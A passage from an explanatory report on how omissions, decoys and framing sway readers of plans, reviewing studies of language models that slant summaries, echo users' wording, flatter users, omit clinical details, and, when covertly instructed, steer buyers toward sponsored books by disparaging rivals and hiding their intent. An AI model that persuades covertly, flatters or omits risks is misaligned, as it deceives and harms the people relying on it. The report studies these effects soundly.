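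| C: one department at a time, in two rounds | 1,150 | 2 of 20 |

Plan C is a decoy for B because it is worse than B on both hours and missing results, but worse than A only on hours. A manager torn between hours and safety now has a simple reason to favour B, which is the only plan that beats another on both counts. Plan C also makes B's extra 400 hours over A look smaller, because they now span 73% of the range from the lowest figure to the highest instead of all of it.

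If every manager had a fixed ranking of the plans, adding C could never increase the number who choose B, because anyone who picks B out of three ranks it above A and would also pick it out of two. But Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that decoys increase the share of people choosing the option they make look better. A rise from 50 managers in 100 to 60 would mean that at least ten either had no fixed ranking or learned something from C, such as that 1,000 hours is not unusually high.

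The decoy effect is fragile. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found it mostly when numbers described the options, and seldom when people saw pictures or tasted the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it that same year, and only 11 gave reliable results. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that people have to notice that the decoy is worse, and must not already have a strong preference. A table of numbers in a plan makes the comparison easy to see, so decoys may work better there than in a shop.

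A third option can also help the second by making it the middle one. If plan C instead took 1,500 hours and no clinic had lost any results, a cautious manager would seriously consider it, and B would look like the compromise. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky tested this with cameras in 1992. People choosing between a cheap and a mid-priced camera split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive one, 22% chose the cheap camera, 57% the mid-priced one and 21% the expensive one. Among people who chose one of the original two, the mid-priced camera's share rose from 50% to 72%. The effect doesn't depend on a button or form, so it should carry over to a written plan, although a manager who knows the budget has less reason to look for a middle option.

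Adding a good alternative can also make people delay a decision. In another 1992 study, Tversky and Eldar Shafir described a one-day sale on a Sony CD player, and 34% of people said they would wait and learn more instead of buying it. When the shop also had a good rival model on sale, 46% preferred to wait. When the rival was clearly inferior, only 24% did. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on the number of options and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. How hard the options are to compare seems to matter more than how many there are. A manager may therefore quickly approve a plan that sets the weekend switch beside a weak alternative, but would have asked for more information if the alternative had been good.

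## What happens when a plan leaves out a risk or an alternative?

A good rival product made shoppers put off buying, so a writer who wants quick approval has a motive to leave out a good alternative. The writer has the same motive to leave out a serious risk. An omission leaves no false statement to correct, so readers have to notice it themselves, then either find the missing information elsewhere or guess how much it would have mattered. To test the guessing separately from the noticing, psychologists told people that the text in front of them was incomplete. On average, people still made too little allowance for what was missing.

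### A list of causes with branches missing

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

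Students who allowed properly for the cuts would have moved the share of the missing branches into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those for professional mechanics who did the same task:

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | "Other" with full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
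| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the students should have moved 39 points into "other" but moved only about 6. They gave the rest to the causes still listed, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a cut tree also thought starting failure was less likely overall. That finding matters more for a plan, because a manager who thinks failure is unlikely has less reason to reject the plan or budget for trouble. But these people only gave estimates and didn't have to adopt or reject anything.

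The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the cuts as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since they moved about 16 of the 38 points they should have moved, or 41%, while students with the same tree moved only 16% of the way. The mechanics fell 23 points short and the students 33, which gives an expert ratio of about 0.7. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the cut one, so the true ratio could be quite different. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also less biased but didn't adjust fully.

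The original explanation for the shortfall is that causes on the page come to mind more easily than causes that aren't. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. One is ambiguity, since a reader may count a missing cause under a remaining branch, for instance by attributing a bad starter motor to the battery. The other is credibility, since a reader may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. The 1978 instructions encouraged that trust by calling the three remaining branches "major deficiencies". A student who knew little about cars could sensibly conclude that anything left off was minor, though a mechanic had less reason to.

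*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) describes a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. This bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. The bias probably doesn't fully explain the car study, because an equal split over four categories would give "other" 25%, and the first group of students gave it only 14%.

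Describing a risk only in general terms can have part of the same effect as leaving it out. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe a general pattern in which an event seems more probable when a description spells out its components, and less probable when it spells out the components of the alternatives. A clinic plan that warns of "technical problems" strictly speaking covers the missing laboratory results, but readers will probably give that risk less weight than if the plan had named it.

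### People who know they have heard one side

The same three psychologists, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), tested the effect of leaving out one whole side of an argument. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, they gave students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to a drugstore's employees on the shop floor, left in handcuffs, and sued the store for false arrest. All the students read the same background, followed by the plaintiff's arguments, the defendant's, both or neither. They then predicted how many of 20 people who had read both sides voted for the plaintiff.

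The experiment made it easy for students to allow for the missing side. They were repeatedly told that the 20 voters had seen both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, and a reader could have guessed most of them. Yet students who read only the plaintiff's case predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's case predicted 9.5. In a second version, actors played the lawyers on video for nearly four minutes each, and the gap widened, with averages of 12.6 and 7.7. People who watched both sides predicted 9.9.

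People who read only one side were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide on average in the first experiment, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. The difference is small, but missing information should have made them less confident. Their predictions were no more accurate, and those based on the plaintiff's case alone were less accurate. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available evidence is, and one side's case is usually more consistent than two opposing ones. In a later experiment, 60% of people asked expected to be more confident after seeing both sides, so most people had the right idea about missing information but didn't apply it.

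The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive and small when the voters were nearly unanimous. So leaving out the case for the gradual move would most affect a manager who would otherwise be undecided.

Asking students one question before they made their predictions removed more than half of the bias. The question was whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Predictions by readers of the two sides differed by 2.7 votes among students who answered it and by 7.1 votes among those who did not. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the bias apparently came from failing to think about that side rather than from underrating it.

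That remedy works when readers can imagine the missing side. The clinic manager can easily imagine the case for moving one department at a time, which is that less can go wrong at once. But the manager can't guess that results went missing at three of twenty clinics. Omitting a fact like that is a harder problem than anything in this experiment.

### An alternative that everybody already knows

The opportunity cost of a choice is whatever the person gives up by making it. Plans often leave it out, perhaps because everybody knows that money not spent on one thing can go to another. In 2009 Shane Frederick and colleagues asked people whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99, and 75% said yes. When the "don't buy" option included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases, 55% said yes. A second study found a larger drop, from 73% to 37%.

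Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments from 12 articles, with 14,005 responses from 12,093 people. The average effect was d = 0.22, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the 2009 experiments. For an option that half the readers would otherwise choose, 0.22 is a shift of about 10 percentage points. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which is a sign of publication bias. Without the 2009 experiments, this pattern disappeared and the average fell to 0.16, or about 7 percentage points.

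The effect is a little surprising, because the reminder tells people nothing new. For the same reason, it may be a poor guide to what happens when a plan omits a specific alternative. If the clinic could extend its current software contract for a year at half price, and the manager doesn't know that, leaving it out withholds new information and could shift the decision by far more than 10 points. We can't estimate how much more from these experiments, because most of them used small variations on the DVD question.

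### Treating silence as bad news

In 1981, the economist Paul Milgrom set out an argument that hiding bad news shouldn't work. Suppose the software supplier writes the clinic's plan and knows how many of the twenty clinics lost laboratory results. The number is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The supplier can state it or leave it out but can't lie, and wants the manager to think it is low.

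If every supplier left the number out, the manager would assume the average, which is 2. A supplier whose number is 0 or 1 would do better by stating it. Once those suppliers do, a missing number must be 2, 3 or 4, so the manager assumes 3. Now a supplier with a 2 does better by stating it. That leaves 3 and 4, so the manager assumes 3.5, and the supplier with a 3 states it too. In the end only a supplier with a 4 has nothing to gain from stating the number, so the manager assumes that a missing number is a 4, and leaving it out doesn't help the supplier.

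The argument holds only if the manager knows that the number exists, that the supplier has it, and whether the supplier would like it to look higher or lower. The supplier must also be able to state the number for free and be unable to lie about it. When a language model leaves out a risk, the reader often can't tell whether the model had that information, because the risk may simply not have been in its sources.

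Suppose the writer has the number only half the time, and the manager can't tell when. Silence is now partly innocent. If writers who know of 3 or 4 clinics keep quiet, silence comes from an uninformed writer five times in seven (average 2) and from a writer hiding a 3 or a 4 the other two times (average 3.5). The manager's best estimate is

(5 × 2 + 2 × 3.5) / 7 ≈ 2.4.

If the writer might plausibly not know how many clinics there are, a perfectly sceptical manager who sees no number in the plan estimates 2.4. A writer who knows of three is therefore better off leaving the number out, while one who knows of two still states it. The true figure in the clinic example is three, so even this manager underestimates the risk.

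Real readers aren't perfectly sceptical either. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a game in which one player, the sender, held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another, the receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and tended to hold back unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender revealed nothing. Senders' forecasts of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who held back more did so in line with their forecasts, so they had apparently judged correctly that withholding information would benefit them.

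The receivers were not suspicious enough when they didn't get repeated feedback. Someone who reads similar reports every day and soon learns the truth about each may therefore become suspicious enough. But a clinic manager who replaces the patient-records software perhaps once a decade gets almost no such practice.

### Moving a reader who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that omission can influence even a reader who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and both start out believing that there is a 30% chance a defendant is guilty. The same numbers can be used in an example about plans.

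Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are sound, and a manager approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no report, the manager approves none of them. With a report that reveals everything, the manager approves the 30 sound ones. A writer who wants more approvals can base the report on a test that every sound plan passes, and that 3 in 7 unsound plans pass too:

| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
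|---|---|---|
| 30 sound plans | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unsound plans | 30 | 40 |

A plan with a favourable report is exactly 50% likely to be sound, so the manager approves it. The manager approves 60 plans in 100, and half of those are unsound. Every report is true, and the manager knows how the test works and weighs the result correctly. But the reports leave out the information that would separate the 30 sound plans from the 30 unsound ones that also passed.

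The reports don't make the manager's decisions any more accurate. With them, the manager correctly approves 30 plans and correctly rejects 40, so 70 of the 100 decisions are right. Rejecting every plan without reading the reports would also be right 70 times, because 70 of the plans are unsound. Complete reports would have made all 100 decisions correct.

The fraction 3 in 7 is the most the writer can get away with. If a share p of plans is sound and the manager requires confidence t, with t higher than p, then at least a share t of the approved plans must be sound, and only p are available. The largest possible share of approvals is therefore

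p / t.

If 30% of plans are sound (p = 0.3) and the manager requires 50% confidence that a plan is sound (t = 0.5), the manager approves at most 60% of plans. A manager who requires 75% confidence approves at most 40%, a quarter of them unsound, and one who requires 90% approves at most 33%. Requiring more confidence therefore protects the manager, even though the writer adapts to the higher threshold.

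The assumptions are strong. The writer has to choose the test before knowing how a particular plan will do on it, and must then report the result honestly. The manager has to know which test was used and how often unsound plans pass it. Both must agree on the 30%, and the manager must approve when the odds are exactly even. The writer must also be able to design any test, including one that unsound plans pass at a rate of exactly 3 in 7. Real tests are cruder than that, so 60% is the most this manager would approve. A manager who believed every favourable report outright would approve all 100 plans, because a writer free to choose any test would pick one that every plan passes.

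It is hard to imagine a prosecutor making this advance commitment in the middle of a case, but perhaps less hard to imagine it of a language model. What the model tends to check and mention is largely fixed before a given manager asks for a plan, and the same tendencies apply to thousands of other plans. But few managers know what those tendencies are, so the theory's assumption of an informed reader is the one most likely to fail in practice.

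Requiring the writer to disclose everything it knows does not prevent this kind of slant either, because a supplier who never asked the other clinics about laboratory results has nothing to disclose. To prevent it, the manager needs a say in what the supplier investigates.

### When leaving something out works

Milgrom's reasoning starts with a manager who wonders how many clinics lost results. A manager who never thinks of that question learns nothing from the plan's silence about it. Omissions therefore have the most effect when the reader has no list of what this type of plan should cover. If a list requires an answer for each item, a missing risk shows up as a blank, and the manager can follow up on an answer of "unknown". However, the car experiments suggest that people treat whatever isn't on a list as unlikely, so a checklist without a line for laboratory results could make the manager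 feel safer than no checklist at all.

A second source corrects the omission if it has the missing fact and a reason to mention it. A company that sells gradual migrations would want to tell the manager about the three clinics. Asking the same language model for another plan is a much weaker check, because whatever its sources or habits left out of the first plan is likely to be missing from the second. Calling one of the twenty clinics would probably help more than either.

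Omissions influence readers more when they trust the writer, because a reader who thinks the writer is thorough and impartial will assume that an unmentioned risk is small. That assumption is correct if the writer really is thorough and impartial. People are probably warier of a supplier on commission than of a language model, which has no obvious stake in the decision. A column about disclosure experiments on the economics site VoxEU urges policymakers to help customers understand what silence means. How suspicious readers should be of AI-written plans depends on how often models leave out important facts and how often reviewers such as clinicians catch the omissions, both of which have to be measured.

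## Do language models slant their summaries and advice without being told to?

Language models slant their summaries and advice even when no company has instructed them to promote anything. The amount of slant depends heavily on the model, and the slant is often not positive. Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers compare a model's text with its source, or with what the same model writes when they reword or reorder the request. Audits measure only the text, but a few experiments have also recorded what people decided after reading it, with mixed results.

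### Summaries that change the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 21.86% of summaries got a different label from their source.

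The researchers also measured whether summaries leaned towards the start of the source. They split each source into three equal parts and used software to score how close in meaning the summary was to each part, with 1 for a perfect match. A summary counted as tilted if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first part than for the middle. On average, 5.94% of summaries were tilted.

The tone shifted in both directions. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries went from neutral to negative, and 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral. No model switched between positive and negative in more than 4% of its summaries. If a clinic manager used these models to condense customer reviews of the new software, the tone would become more neutral more often than it would become more positive.

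The true rate of change may be well below a fifth, because the labels contain errors. GPT-4o-mini, which assigned the labels, matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time, according to the replies to peer reviewers of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), a revised version of the paper. If it made independent mistakes on source and summary at that rate, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone. The measured rate on product reviews was between 14.5% and 16% for three of the four models. But the mistakes are probably not independent, since a summary shares much of its content with its source, so some of the measured change is likely to be real.

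Some of the changes may also be improvements. In one of the paper's examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps, complains about its storage and ends by sending it back. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but negative seems fair for a product the customer returned. One peer reviewer objected that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that without human summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether models do it badly. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's own judgement. That reply works well for tone but less well for emphasis, because any summary has to leave out most of its source.

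The four models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, were all small or old. The researchers later added two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which mostly did worse. These two changed the tone of 46% and 42% of the interviews, and 13% to 24% of their summaries were tilted towards the start. Including them raised the averages in the published version, by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), to 26.42% for changes in tone and 10.12% for tilt towards the start. Neither model is close to the strongest ones in use in late 2026, whose rates could be quite different.

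The team also tried 18 remedies, some of them aimed at invented facts instead of tone or emphasis. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B on product reviews:

| Remedy | Average closeness to the three parts | Tone changed | Tilted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarise each third separately | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 21.2% | 11.5% |
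| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased | 0.889 | 15.2% | 22.9% |

All four remedies made the tilt worse. Only one reduced changes of tone, by less than a percentage point, and did so by suppressing negative words, which is itself a slant. Summarising each third separately doubled the tilt, which is odd because that method gives the middle as much space as the start. The 0.05 cut-off, which one reviewer called arbitrary, may be detecting something other than neglect of the middle.

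### What one slanted summary did to buyers

Press reports made a much stronger claim, that people are more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. The published version of the paper reports an experiment on this, which the first version left for later work. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, they said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after a summary and 52.3% after an original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says customers are 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%.

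This experiment measured people's stated choices, but the summaries it used were unusual. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say they picked cases in which the model had wrongly summarized a neutral or negative review as positive. Only about 4% of all review summaries from the four original models had this error. If those summaries raise purchases by 31 points and the rest have no effect, the average increase is a little over 1 point. The more common change, from positive to neutral, presumably makes people less likely to buy.

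The researchers also compared a slanted summary with a full review, not with an accurate summary, so part of the 31 points may come from brevity. The experiment shows that a badly wrong summary can greatly mislead people, but not that AI summaries in general make people buy.

### The user's own wording comes back as advice

Anyone who asks a model for advice has to describe the situation, and that description frames it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes to test how much this framing affects the advice. Each scenario asked about one action, such as having a treatment, with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. One version of the prompt gave the chance that the action would succeed, another gave the chance that it would fail, and a third was worded neutrally. Seven models, including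 GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

The researchers obtained 6,644 matched sets of three valid answers. Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.285 points on average. It changed the answer in 32.41% of sets, but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common changes were from "uncertain" to "no" (1,301 sets) and from "yes" to "uncertain" (681 sets), so about nine changes in ten were a single step towards caution. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They rated the advice after loss wording as riskier in tone and more directive, by about 0.3 points each on a five-point scale.

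Chance variation can't explain this. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers to opposite wordings disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for repeated answers to the same wording.

A manager who is anxious about late reopenings might therefore ask about a switch after which "2 of 20 reopened late", get a wary answer and take it for an independent opinion, even though part of that wariness would be the manager's own. The effect would probably be small here, because it shrank as success became more likely, from 0.535 points at a 20% chance of success to 0.109 at 80%. Nobody in the study acted on the advice, so the study measured only what the models wrote.

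Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found much larger effects. Their models chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios built like the disease problem, each in both gain and loss wording. Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven cards with further facts, or none. The table gives the drop, in percentage points, in the share of safe choices when the wording changed from gains to losses:

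| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini had gaps of 28 to 66 points however many cards they read. The gaps shrank for the other four models, but most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed those models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

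The answer options explain much of the difference between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues let models answer "uncertain", and 98% of the changes they recorded were to or from that answer. Chandramouli and Gernand required a choice between A and B, so a model with only a slight leaning still had to pick one, and a small change in that leaning could reverse its choice.

The wording also made models more cautious in one study and readier to gamble in the other, because the studies reworded different things. Zhang and colleagues reworded the prospects of a single action, which became less attractive when they described its failures. Chandramouli and Gernand reworded both options, and "400 units are lost for certain" makes the safe option sound bad. The clinic manager could run into either effect. "Should we switch in one weekend?" resembles the questions in the first study, and "One weekend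 or six months?" is closer to those in the second.

The results also depend on which models are tested. Chandramouli and Gernand had all six of their models answer without reasoning first, and they cite an earlier finding that reasoning models were largely unaffected by whether risky choices were worded as gains or losses. Reasoning seems to help less with advice, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their answer in about a third of Zhang's sets. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, changed its answer in 63% of Zhang's sets, more than any other model in that study.

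Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they made the safe choice 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics and always came in the same order, so the wording may not have caused the gap. The students had no AI advice, so their choices don't show how a model's slant affects its readers.

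### Preferences that nobody requested

The order of the options in a request can also influence the recommendation. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to pick one of five invented hotels, and randomised each hotel's price, rating, other features and place on the list. On average, the models were 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to recommend a hotel lower on the list than the one at the top. A model choosing at random would recommend each hotel 20% of the time.

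Hardly any of the models matched that average. Position had almost no effect on most models' choices, while Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the top hotel by about 26 points. If all 12 models count equally, it alone contributes about two of the roughly three points in the average. This fits the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, in which most models chose about equally from every position.

A reader couldn't detect this preference from the explanations. The models had to give a reason for each choice, but list position appeared in at most 0.7% of their reasons. The hotel's brand appeared in 55% of one model's reasons, although brand had very little influence on the recommendations overall.

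Other preferences appear however the request is ordered or worded. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. Compared with a global stock fund, the suggested portfolios carried more of all five risks the researchers measured: they favoured American companies, were concentrated in a few sectors, followed recent trends, relied more on actively managed investments and had higher fees. Adding corrective instructions to the prompt only partly helped.

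The audit tested early models, including ChatGPT 3.5. It compared their advice with a world index fund, which is a demanding benchmark because many private investors don't hold one either. The audit shows that the advice was worse than a simple alternative, but not that people who followed it did worse than they would have on their own.

Omissions are harder to audit, because the auditor has to know what the text should have contained, as doctors do for their own appointments. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month trial in 2024 of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The doctors checked 356 drafts for missing information that they would have included themselves. They found omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and invented information in 11.5%. They judged that an omission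 in each of seven drafts (2%) could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of the seven left out a patient's weight loss and fatigue, and another left out a scan that the doctor had discussed.

The 31 doctors in the trial produced 7,545 notes with the software. At the same rate, about 150 of those drafts would have had a serious omission, though seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate may be higher, because the doctors worked mostly from memory, typically about four hours after the appointment, and could have forgotten the same things the software missed. The 18% may not apply to plans, because a model drafting a plan has to work out which risks are relevant, while a note records a conversation that has already happened.

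### Advice that agrees with the user

A model can also take its slant from the user's opinions. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people endorsed 40 actions in 100, for example, the models would endorse about 60. In their three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic model weakened people's intentions to act for the good of others.

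*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered people and offered disproportionately many points in favour of what they already leaned towards, but its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted this wrongly. The shift was weaker when the researchers made the model more sycophantic. Sycophancy influenced people's choices, but the information in the advice usually outweighed it.

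Slanted advice can have a moderating effect. Suppose the clinic manager leans towards the weekend switch and has thought of three reasons for it and none against. The model gives four reasons in favour, three of which the manager already had, and two against. Its answer favours the switch by two to one, but the manager has learned one new reason for it and two against. Advice has this effect only if the user starts out more one-sided than the model. Somebody who has already considered both sides has less to learn from the advice, so flattery could matter more. The effect also doesn't help users notice a risk that the model never mentions.

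The two sets of findings are compatible, because sycophantic advice can be worse than candid advice and still better than none. Longer conversations could reduce that benefit. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, points out that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer somebody talks to a model. The Cheng study covered only brief exchanges, whereas a manager might revise a plan with a model over dozens of messages.

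### Where the slant comes from

A faithful summary of a slanted source will also be slanted. Alessa and colleagues measured how far summaries departed from their sources, so a model that summarized a supplier's brochure in an equally positive tone would show no change in tone. Training data may have a similar influence on a larger scale. Winder and colleagues attribute the slant in investment advice to the heavy coverage of American companies and certain sectors in the text that models learn from. This is plausible, but they tested finished models and could not vary the training data.

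The evidence that the prompt causes slant is much better, because researchers can change only the prompt. The hotel audit varied the order, and Zhang and colleagues varied the wording. When their prompts gave the chances of both success and failure, answers differed between the two wordings in only about 7% of cases, about as often as when the same wording was repeated.

Training on human approval could add its own slant. Developers show people pairs of answers, fit a reward score that predicts which answer people prefer, and train the model to write answers that score highly. But people can reward only what they notice. Someone comparing two plans for the clinic can see which reads more smoothly, but usually can't see that it doesn't mention the missing laboratory results.

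A small preference among these raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose they prefer the plan without the awkward risk 55 times in 100. In the standard formula, the two plans' reward scores then differ by

ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20.

Training multiplies the odds that the model omits the risk by e^(0.20/β), where β measures how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to omit the risk half the time would now omit it 88% of the time. If β is 1, it would omit the risk only 55% of the time. The same process would make the model more candid if the raters knew about the laboratory results and preferred the plan that mentioned them.

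It is less clear how much of the slant in real models comes from approval training. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested, which is what approval training would produce if people like to hear that they are right. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic model, and that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. Models could also have learned to be agreeable from the text they were first trained on. Comparing the same model before and after approval training, on the same requests for a plan, would help separate these explanations.

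## How far can a language model steer people when told to favour one option?

A company that runs a chatbot can give it hidden instructions to promote a particular product. In two experiments from 2026, such instructions led about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else to choose the promoted product. One experiment was about books, where the choice is a matter of taste, and the other was about index funds, where one answer was right. Both measured deliberate steering, which may be much stronger than any steering a model does without instructions.

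### Sponsored books

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average. If the promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book.

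One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the model searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of them sponsored.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book once told |
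|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The chatbot with neutral descriptions and the one told to persuade had the same interface and listed the books in the same order, so the 34-point difference in how many people chose a sponsored book comes from what the models wrote. Without persuasion, 73% of people chose an unsponsored book, so persuasion moved almost half of them (34 out of 73). Placing the sponsored books first had much less effect. With the neutral chatbot, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was about 7 points above chance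 and not reliably different from the search page's.

Results were similar for all five models, but each group had only about 80 people per model, so differences of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.

The share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, which is within the margin of error. The true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of about 12 points. The researchers tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. This is decent evidence that the labels had little effect here, though they may have had some.

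The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Most people who failed to detect the promotion did not suspect any bias. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Hiding the chatbot's intent reduced the share who reported bias to 15%. It also reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 20 points, though that share was still 14 points higher than with the neutral chatbot.

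After choosing, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group preferred the dollar, so perhaps few cared much which book they got. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

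### What the models wrote to sell them

To find out how the models persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that play one down. They used three newer models to check every description for each strategy, and counted a strategy as present only if all three found it. The three models' labels agreed closely with those of two human coders.

The table shows the three strategies that best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book. The first two columns of figures give the percentage-point difference in how often the models used each strategy on sponsored and non-sponsored books. The last column gives an estimate of how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book when the model used the strategy on every book of one kind and none of the other, compared with using it equally often on both.

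| Strategy | Open persuasion | Hidden persuasion | Link with choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about unsponsored books | 55 | 38 | 21 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of unsponsored books | 42 | 8 | 19 points |
| Tying the sponsored book to the user's tastes | 65 | 33 | 12 points |

The two strongest predictors both concern the rival books. The openly persuasive models used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books, and praise was so common that its effect is hard to estimate. Plainly false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points between sponsored and rival books. The models also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

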